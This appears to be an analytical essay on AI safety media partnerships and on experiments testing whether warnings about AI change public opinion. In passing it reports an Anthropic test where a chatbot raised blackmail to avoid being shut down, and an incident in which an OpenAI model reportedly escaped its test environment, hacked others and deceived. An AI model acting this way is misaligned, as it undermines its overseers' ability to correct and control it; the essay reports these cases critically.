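In a media partnership, an organisation funds, supplies or works with people who already have an audience. These partnerships differ mainly in what the money pays for and who decides the content.

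Sponsorship is the simplest arrangement. ControlAI paid to sponsor an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, as a software company might. The sponsor usually has some say over the message, and the creator protects the channel's style. Some marketing firms pay creators by result instead. Urban Legend, which works mostly with right-wing influencers, has paid them for each click, sign-up or donation their links bring in. This rewards influencers for getting people to click, whether or not those people understand the subject any better.

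A grant gives creators more freedom. The Future of Life Institute chooses among applications and the creator makes the content, but the institute's list of priorities still affects which subjects get covered. In the Manifund funding proposal *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, a French AI safety centre offers creators advice instead of money. It would check scripts for accuracy and introduce creators to researchers, but leave the tone to them. This is cheap and keeps creators independent, but the centre cannot ensure that a video ever appears.

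Organisations can also pay for articles. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation from November 2026, found signs that several of the pro-industry articles influencers were sharing had been paid for. One site had filed four of its five articles in these campaigns as sponsored. A reader who follows a trusted influencer's link to what looks like a news story may therefore mistake two paid messages for two independent sources.

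Unlike paid articles, journalism grants normally leave the newsroom in control of what it publishes. A foundation might pay a reporter's salary for a year or cover the cost of a series. Even if the funder never sees a draft, the grant can still affect coverage, because a newspaper with a funded AI reporter will run more stories about AI and fewer about something else. Many campaigners pay nothing and instead supply journalists with research, interviews and access. ControlAI attributes 18 media publications about superintelligence to its work.

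In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles, for example to train models or answer users' questions. The payment is for the articles, not for favourable coverage, but it means the newspaper earns money from a company it reports on. Newspapers usually handle this by disclosing the deal, as in the Inquirer's article, which the Washington Post originally produced. After an OpenAI executive's criticism of "doomers", the article includes a note that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. It also quotes a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices.

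One article can't show whether licensing deals lead newspapers to cover AI companies more favorably. A good test would look at how a newspaper's coverage of a company changed after a deal, and compare that with the change over the same period at similar newspapers that signed no deal. It would need to measure the tone of the stories that ran and count the ones editors chose not to run, which is difficult. Newspapers without a deal aren't always neutral, since one that is suing an AI company over its articles also has money at stake.

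### What a partner adds, and what it costs

The videos ControlAI posted on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and the first months of 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration in 2025 had 1.6 million, and the SciShow episode had 1.8 million. ControlAI could pay for one video and reach an audience the creator had spent years building. Many of those viewers would never have looked for a video about extinction. But a view only shows that someone started watching, perhaps because they like the presenter, and they may have stopped before the part about AI.

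Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to work out how much attention AI safety videos buy for each dollar. GiveWell is an organisation that compares charities by what they achieve with a donation, and Abramovitch and Chen wanted something similar for AI safety. They start with the time people spend watching and multiply it by three scores:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

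Qa is the value of the audience. An average person scores 1, and people with more influence or resources score higher. Qf is how well the video conveys its message and how important that message is, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the funder wants to say. Dividing the result by the cost gives a score per dollar. The cost includes the creator's unpaid time, minus any income from advertising and sponsors.

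Good AI safety channels came out at roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, which Abramovitch and Chen compared with other ways of buying attention. The row for Miles in the table below uses their estimates of 31.6 million viewer-minutes and $1 million in costs, their audience score of 12 for him, and a score of 1 for each of the other two factors.

| Way of buying attention | Minutes per dollar | After quality adjustment |
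|---|---|---|
| Paying people the average global wage to watch | 10 | not given |
| Promoting an existing video on YouTube | 8 | not given |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | 8 | 24 |
| Robert Miles's videos | 32 | about 380 |

Before the adjustment, Miles's videos buy four times as much attention as a Super Bowl advertisement. Afterwards they buy about 16 times as much, mostly because of the audience score. That score rests on informal conversations with about 50 people, all of whom named Miles first when asked about AI safety YouTubers, and three of whom said they worked in the field because of him. This is a sensible weight for a donor who wants to recruit researchers. A donor who wants the general public to understand AI risk should arguably treat every viewer alike, and would then get much closer to the figures in the first column. (The advertising figures also leave out the cost of making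 the advertisement.)

The underlying data were uncertain too. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI videos, replied that the estimate of viewing time for his short videos was too low by a factor of ten and that the costs were wrong. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data but defended the cost figure because it included weeks that Trazzi had worked without pay. Trazzi also pointed out that people watched about 12% of his most popular podcasts, not the 33% used in the estimate where creators had not supplied data. The idea that video is cheap has still influenced plans. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cited about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to justify a paid programme for twenty people.

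A more basic objection is that minutes watched are the wrong measure. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi recalls a critic's point that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a very short video. Trazzi suggested measuring action directly, citing a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that was entirely about emailing politicians with ControlAI's tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Trazzi believes, from conversations with the people involved, that a collaboration between ControlAI and a larger channel produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views.

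If that is right, the video with fewer views was better at getting people to contact politicians. But neither views nor emails measure persuasion. The people who wrote may already have been worried about AI and only needed to be shown how to contact a politician.

### Which campaigns have measured their effect

Views measure reach. To show persuasion, a campaign also needs a control group.

ControlAI has published more about its results than most groups. It reports that more than 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. It also reports that roughly half of the British lawmakers it briefs later support its campaign, and that more than 110 have done so. These figures don't measure whether public attitudes changed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside evaluation, compared its recruitment of lawmakers with that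 of eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote. It concluded that further funding for this work was likely to be among the most cost-effective options for people who take extinction from AI seriously. That conclusion is based on meetings with politicians, so it doesn't show whether the YouTube videos worked.

Others have tested messages or plan to. The Seismic Foundation asked people which messages they found compelling, and the European fund intends its grants to lead to message tests. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations, says it will base its campaigns on messages "proven to move people from concern to action". A survey at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did measure attitudes before and after, but only among that event's audience.

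### Complaints about the campaigns

Critics of the industry's campaigns complain most about hidden funding. Lorenz identified two family influencers who labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the sponsor, so their followers could not tell that the money came from people with a stake in AI. Model Republic, a publication of the watchdog group The Midas Project, estimates that more than 80 influencers on X have probably received money to share mostly pro-industry articles. Most of their posts had no label. The investigation relies on tracking links that pass through an address only Urban Legend seems to use, so the evidence of payment is strong but indirect. Urban Legend declined to comment. Only three of the articles took a cautious view of AI, but the campaigns did not always serve the largest AI companies. Many attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke".

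Safety groups have faced the same complaint. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary on who is creating anxiety about AI, recounts a video by the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder. She said a lobbying firm had offered her a high fee and a finished script to warn that AI would destroy humanity, but would not name its client. She refused. Without the client's name, nobody can connect the offer to any of the campaigns described above. The Future of Life Institute requires everyone it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". That is a clearer rule than the influencers in Lorenz's article seem to have followed, though it leaves the form of the disclosure open. Naming the sponsor doesn't always reveal the original source of the money. Neither Build American AI nor Public First Action has to publish its donors, though Anthropic has announced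 its own donations.

Some accusations of secret funding are even weaker. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that wealthy investors have been spreading the idea that China pays local activists to oppose American data centres, despite a lack of evidence.

Green's case suggests that a creator can accept sponsorship without adopting the sponsor's view. After the paid SciShow episode, he said in a statement that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but that he takes a range of views seriously and wants his audience to hear them. His critics could reply that viewers heard a warning on his channel that he doesn't fully believe.

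Another complaint is that creators exaggerate the danger to get clicks. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot raised the possibility of blackmail as a way to stop people shutting it down. Hardly anyone watched it. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. Spartz credits the new title, though YouTube's recommendations might have helped the video anyway.

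The title had some basis in the paper, and people who watched the whole video may have come away well informed. But more people see a title than watch the video, and those who scrolled past would have learned only that AI was somehow connected to murder, not that this was an experiment or how the researchers had set it up. Huxiu makes a similar criticism of reports that a model chose blackmail 96% of the time in Anthropic's tests. Many headlines and short videos left out that the researchers had deliberately closed off the model's acceptable options.

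The usual defence is that a careful explanation does no good if nobody watches it. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, told the Frame fellows that technical terms such as "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to most people. This supports using plain language, but it doesn't justify choosing the most frightening word in a long paper. Spartz has since moved towards fictional scenarios of AI takeover, because stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". These scenarios may well attract more viewers, but on the definitions used here, a larger audience is evidence of reach and possibly concern, not of understanding.

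The most serious accusation is incitement. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, industry figures including Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, blamed inflammatory language from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This suggests that the account's owner knew of the book, but not that the book led to the attack. A single case also can't show whether warnings about extinction make violence more likely.

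The industry also uses the word "doomer" in a dispute over safety groups' motives. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse the groups of holding back American progress and of promoting regulation that would help Anthropic. The groups are connected to Anthropic through two of the safety movement's most influential donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, who were early investors in the company. Anthropic says good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI developer, including itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that advocates are raising the alarm to help AI companies, but sees a real risk that many in the movement will be "too cozy" with those companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Whether regulation would help Anthropic depends on the rules. Expensive safety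 tests might keep out smaller competitors, while the global slowdown that Team Human wants would restrict Anthropic too.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, goes further and blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. The timing doesn't fit well, because most of the rise in Pew's measure of concern came between 2022 and 2023, before the Future of Life Institute's accelerator or ControlAI's paid videos existed. His explanation fits adults under 30 better, since their concern kept rising until 2026 and they probably watch more content creators than older people do, but their fear for jobs also rose over those years.

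Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, objects to the money on both sides. She thinks it has polarised the field, so that politicians treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute emphasises the breadth of opposition to AI companies, with Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". Hickok does not object to working together, since her organisation signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside Cumming's. Public First Action seems to think that conservatives still need convincing. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to increase their support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

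## Does a warning about AI change people's minds?

Warnings about AI make people more negative about it, at least until the end of the survey. In randomised experiments, Americans who read a page of bad news about AI were less hopeful than those who didn't. Their support for new rules changed less, and one research team that surveyed its participants again about two months later found no remaining effect on their policy views. The evidence is weakest for warnings about extinction, because researchers have mostly tested those without a control group.

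### Articles about catastrophe

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 100 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The 97 people who passed a reading test answered questions about AI before and after reading the excerpts. Afterwards, they saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing.

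Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Here the two hypotheses are that the average answer changed and that it didn't. A factor of 1 means that both predict the data equally well, so the data favour neither. If a sceptic thinks the odds are 10 to 1 against a change, a factor of 5 in favour of a change should shift those odds to 2 to 1 against, and a factor of 100 should shift them to 10 to 1 in favour. Unlike the more familiar p-value, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there was no change, which is stronger than failing to find one.

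The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. A large factor means we can be more certain that the average moved, not that it moved far. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so the factor doesn't show what caused the change.

The result on safety testing has another weakness. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions before and after, in the same order for everyone. If the second set happened to produce gloomier answers, confidence would seem to fall even if no opinion had changed. The other 718 participants read neutral articles and answered the same questions, so they could have served as a control group, but the researchers didn't use them in the main test of the warnings.

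The articles had a less clear effect on some opinions closer to their subject. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI, and it favoured no change in their views on whether AI would replace human workers. With 97 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest rise in fear of losing control. Still, the articles seem to have lowered readers' general opinion of AI more reliably than they raised any particular worry.

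### Does it matter if a text makes AI sound human?

Hou and colleagues tested warnings as a side question in a study of whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers believe, as critics of such language fear. They took neutral articles about either chatbots' language models or recommendation systems (the software that suggests what to watch or buy) and wrote two versions of each. For language models, one version said that nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

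The wording made little difference. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures. The result was inconclusive for the other measure, whether AI would come to equal human teachers. This finding is better supported than the one about the warnings because it compares randomly assigned groups. But it covers only one session of reading, and people see phrases like these every day for years. An effect too small to find among a few hundred readers might also matter across a country.

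### Why a median can jump when few people move

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event in March 2026. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. He then discussed it for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the existential risk from AI, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

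Most of the gap comes from how people answered. They chose one of seven ranges, and the analysis replaced each range with its midpoint: 2.5%, 12.5%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 87.5% or 97.5%. The median is the answer of the middle person, the 45th of 89, so it could only be one of those seven numbers.

Suppose that 30 people choose a range below 40%, 16 choose 40–60% and 43 choose something higher. The 45th person is in the 40–60% range, so the median is 50%. If two people then move from that range to 60–80%, only 44 are left at 60% or below. The 45th person is now in the 60–80% range, so the median jumps to 70%, although the mean has risen by less than half a percentage point.

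At Harvard, 29 people went up, 6 went down and 54 gave the same answer both times, so the mean is the better guide to the change. Even the mean is approximate, because someone who went from 59% to 61% counts as having moved by 20 points.

People who had heard least about the subject moved most:

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
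| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The pattern is consistent with learning, since people who already knew the arguments had less to learn, but newcomers may also defer more readily to a confident speaker. The fall among experts comes from two people, and everyone rated their own familiarity after the event, which might have changed how much they felt they had known. Other evidence also suggests that specialists are hard to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read texts about AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to show that the texts had any effect.

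The Harvard audience was unusual because they had chosen to spend an evening hearing about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate before the talk was already 50%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023 to a similar question, which did not assume that companies would carry on unimpeded. About half of the 180 people who came are missing from the analysis, and there was no control group. Soares and Kestin, who wrote the paper, were also the two people on stage. Anonymous polling will have reduced the pressure to please them, but probably did not remove it.

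### Why counting the people who moved overstates an effect

Early tests of extinction warnings lacked a control group, which would have exposed a problem with how they measured awareness. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study in which Alexia Georgiadis showed American and Dutch adults news articles or videos about extinction from AI, in ten surveys of 50 people each. She counted an item as raising someone's awareness if their estimate of the chance of extinction rose, and as having "no effect" if it stayed the same or fell. She scored people's rankings of likely causes of human extinction in much the same way. By that measure, the items raised awareness in 26% to 64% of people, and in 40% on average.

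Georgiadis's rule counts chance rises in people's estimates as successes and doesn't subtract chance falls. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of extinction, watch a film about gardening and estimate it again. Few people have an exact figure in mind, so even if nobody's mind has changed, 40 might repeat their first answer, 30 give a higher one and 30 give a lower one. The average could stay the same, but under the rule the film would have raised awareness of AI in 30% of its audience. Subtracting the falls helps. At Harvard, for instance, 33% went up and 7% went down, a net 26%.

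The average estimate in the ten surveys rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This is better evidence because random rises and falls tend to cancel out in an average, but the surveys had no control group. And someone who has just watched Elon Musk warn about AI will naturally think of AI when asked what could end humanity, whether or not the video was convincing.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory used the same design to test seven more items on 350 Americans. Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 points. Before seeing any of the items, 12.3% of these participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from 6.9% in the first round four months earlier. The Observatory suggests that news coverage around ChatGPT caused this increase. People have heard far more about AI since then, so results from those months may not apply to an audience today.

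Asking people whether their own views have changed gives even weaker evidence. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which 79% of participants said they had become more concerned after about three minutes of material on catastrophic risk. To answer, they had to remember how concerned they had been before and judge whether the material had changed that. It was also obvious which answer the organiser hoped for.

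### What experiments with a control group find

Hou and colleagues used openly alarming articles partly because an earlier experiment suggested that such texts can shift opinion. In that experiment, from May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks to jobs, health care, public safety and education, while others read a matching article on its benefits. The control group read nothing more. On a seven-point scale, readers of the risk article expected AI's impact to be 0.8 points worse than the control group did. Readers of the benefits article expected it to be better than the control group did, but by only half as much.

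This is much better evidence than a pre/post study, with one flaw. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The article groups therefore lost some of their least patient members and may no longer have been comparable to the control group. That could explain a small difference, though probably not one of 0.8 points.

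A very short warning may do almost nothing. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested a one-sentence warning on a probability sample of US adults in March 2020. The warning included the phrase "many dangers" and the claim that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.41 among people who read the warning and 2.50 among people who read no message, a difference that could be due to chance. Pictures of murderous film robots had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who got both the pictures and the warning.

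Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found large effects on a narrower subject, people's views of AI's effect on the environment. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental costs, its environmental benefits, or nothing, then asked them to rate its effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5, slightly positive. Reading about energy use and emissions lowered the rating by 29 points, and reading about energy savings raised it by 21. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

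The bad news also affected opinions that the text hadn't addressed. It lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points on the same kind of scale, but the good news didn't raise them. This might mean that bad news about one aspect of AI damages its whole reputation, which would matter to campaigners who choose a popular issue hoping to raise concern about a less popular one. But Brodeur and colleagues point out that their two texts weren't matched. The negative one was about AI in general, while the positive one was mostly about saving energy in buildings, so the negative one was more likely to affect people's wider views.

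In several of these experiments, the people whose views changed were those who didn't already agree. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, gave people in the United States, Germany and Italy a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic version made readers more likely to mention job losses as a reason for political action, and most of that increase came from people who had started out optimistic. So warnings can influence people who aren't already worried, and a campaign has less to gain when its audience is, as the Harvard audience was.

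Some audiences find catastrophe too far-fetched to worry about. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which liberals and conservatives turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard a message (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script described the "Hugging Face" incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious found that this script made the danger plausible to both groups and horrified many participants.

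A real incident may well persuade people who distrust company bosses. But the firm gives no figures, didn't assign people to scripts at random, and changed other parts of the script between rounds. The second version also acknowledged that the risk sounds like science fiction, which might have helped by itself.

### From worry to policy and action

Warnings change support for rules less than they change opinions of AI. In the May 2024 experiment, the article on risks raised support for federal regulation by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, a quarter of its effect on expectations about AI. Brodeur and colleagues found that their negative text raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by about 5 points on the 200-point scale. Support was already high in their control group, at about 42, which left less room for it to rise.

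A warning can also raise concern without changing policy views. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of their 2,440 US participants that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and told a control group nothing. Together, the three messages increased concern about unemployment caused by technology, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining. An earlier date generally didn't worry people more than a later one. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

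The experiment by Battiston and colleagues is the largest, with 11,418 people. The pessimistic statement did raise the share who wanted politicians to intervene, by 6.7 points from 64% in the control group. Its readers had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, so they gave it more attention than most people give a politician.

Battiston and colleagues then measured something closer to action. Participants could choose one of three petitions on the website Change.org, and a link at the end of the survey let them sign it. The pessimistic statement had no clear effect on willingness to sign any of them. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing. Around 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did. A campaign that counted intentions would have overestimated its signatures more than tenfold. (The researchers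 couldn't link the actual signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning produced more of them.)

*Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment on German tax advisers, tracked people's behavior for longer. Information about automation changed employers' beliefs and their plans to adopt AI, but it had no detectable effect on whether their firms advertised jobs over the following months. The estimate was precise enough to rule out even a moderate effect. This is a demanding test, because hiring depends on much besides beliefs about AI. Emailing a politician is much easier, but none of these experiments measured whether people did so.

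### How long the effect lasts

A field experiment by Yotam Margalit and a colleague, described in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, showed an effect that lasted for days. In February 2023, American workers on an online platform were paid to rate eight experts' comments on AI. Some workers saw mostly negative comments and others saw mostly positive ones, while a control group rated comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, everyone received a survey, apparently from a different employer, about using algorithms in government decisions.

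The disguise is the best feature of the design, because workers who had no reason to connect the survey with the task had no reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Those who had read negative comments were 8 points less likely than the control group to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Positive comments raised support by 12 points. These were among the larger effects, and the comments made little difference to support for using AI in decisions such as parole. The survey also asked only about AI in government, not about AI as a danger.

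Battiston and colleagues waited longer, surveying 2,991 of their participants again about two months after the first survey. They found no difference between the groups in demand for political action or in support for any particular policy. If the four groups were of similar size, each had about 750 people. That is enough to detect the original 6.7-point effect if it had fully persisted, but the survey could have missed a remaining effect of 2 or 3 points. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the US election and the German government fell, and either event might have overshadowed a short text about automation. Battiston and colleagues also suggest that their statements only brought existing thoughts to mind, and that the effect of new information would last longer.

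The Existential Risk Observatory didn't measure how long the effects it found lasted, but cites earlier research in which about half of an effect persisted. Recent experiments on political persuasion by AI chatbots suggest that this may be too optimistic, though they covered issues other than AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again, and the effect of human persuaders had disappeared.

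Besides fading, a warning's effect may be smaller outside a survey, because people in a survey pay attention to material they might ignore elsewhere. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that one openly persuasive conversation in a survey had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion by an AI assistant. Hidden persuasion is weaker by design, so the setting doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a message will persuade people as much in their social media feeds as it does in a survey. Real campaigns can repeat a message for months, which might make up for some of the difference, but no experiment described here tested repeated warnings about AI.

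### Did anyone learn anything?

None of these experiments tested whether people understood AI's risks better after a warning. Battiston and colleagues asked factual questions before anyone read a statement but didn't repeat them afterward. Only 24% of their control group knew that language models work by prediction. Hou and colleagues asked participants nine questions about what they had just read, but used the scores only to exclude people who hadn't read carefully.

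People's own sense of how much they know is a poor measure of their understanding, and it moved in opposite directions in these two cases. After the Harvard event, the audience was more confident in its estimates of the risk, and the least informed gained the most confidence. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, people who had read any of the texts, hopeful or alarming, rated themselves 4 to 5 points out of 100 less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, even though they had just read more about the subject. Perhaps reading made them realise how much they didn't know, in which case their lower ratings reflected slightly better understanding.

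## Which AI risks move people most, and does one crowd out another?

Critics of extinction warnings say they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost privacy. This claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, spread in 2023 after AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". An essay in the magazine *Noema* warned that talk of extinction could distract regulators, the public and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

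Many critics also think extinction is less urgent. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the statement, argues that a "rogue human" using AI is likely to do any given harm long before a rogue AI could. That could be true even if extinction warnings distract nobody. An experiment can test whether hearing about one risk makes people care less about the other, but it can't settle which deserves priority.

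### Do extinction headlines lower concern about present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, run on an online survey platform between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

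One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so the texts would differ in subject but not in style or political slant.

Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened. (The first study asked only about capability, in a question that the researchers later thought might mix up likelihood and impact.) If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who had just read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. Mostly they didn't:

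| Judgement about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 |
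| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 |

Only the first of these effects is statistically clear. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would pass by chance even if all were false, so they corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 in the second study narrowly missed the corrected threshold. A fall is plausible because a biased hiring tool may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the third study repeated the question and found no fall, and its estimate is precise enough to make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

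The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about the same, which seems odd because existential harm includes human extinction. They also gave AI's benefits a similar impact rating, so perhaps the question about "significant" impact didn't measure how bad people thought an outcome would be.

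### Competition for news space, laws and money

A single reading session can't show whether extinction crowds out other subjects in public life. A survey respondent can rate both extinction and bias as serious risks, but an editor with room for one article has to choose between them. If the editor chooses extinction, readers miss the article on bias. To measure the effect of missing it, researchers would have to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about bias. Hoes and Gilardi's test of distraction compared people who read about extinction with people who had read nothing.

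Extinction has taken up a fairly small part of the news about AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI, published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7% covered existential risks, compared with 13% for discrimination and bias and 25% for economic risks. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). These figures are averages over almost three years, so extinction could still have pushed other stories out for a few weeks in mid-2023. An AI model sorted the articles, and in a check against human coders it put about 15% of the harms in a plainly wrong category.

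The only evidence about laws comes from examples. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction hypothesis as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies steer that debate towards the future, and leads politicians to focus on AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms.

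Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for either premise. They argue that ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and that executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The researchers accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective.

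One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which pays for warnings about AI, but readers can check the examples themselves. The examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while others talk about extinction, but politicians might still have done more about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers.

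Whether AI safety draws funding away from work on present harms is just as hard to judge. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. But that money was diverted only if it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, and a funder that chose AI safety because it feared catastrophe might well have spent it on something unrelated to AI. Groups that work on present harms also kept their funding after the 2023 statement. Three months later, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years.

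So extinction warnings probably don't make individual readers care less about present harms. It remains unknown whether the warnings have reduced the attention those harms get in newspapers or parliaments, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

### Which messages people find most compelling

Campaigners usually have time for only one message. The Seismic Foundation's message test asked participants to judge which messages would make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

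The scores are relative, so they don't measure whether a message works at all. Each theme had only three messages, so one low-scoring message could greatly lower the theme's average. This happened to mental health, which would have scored neutral without a first-person message about an AI therapist.

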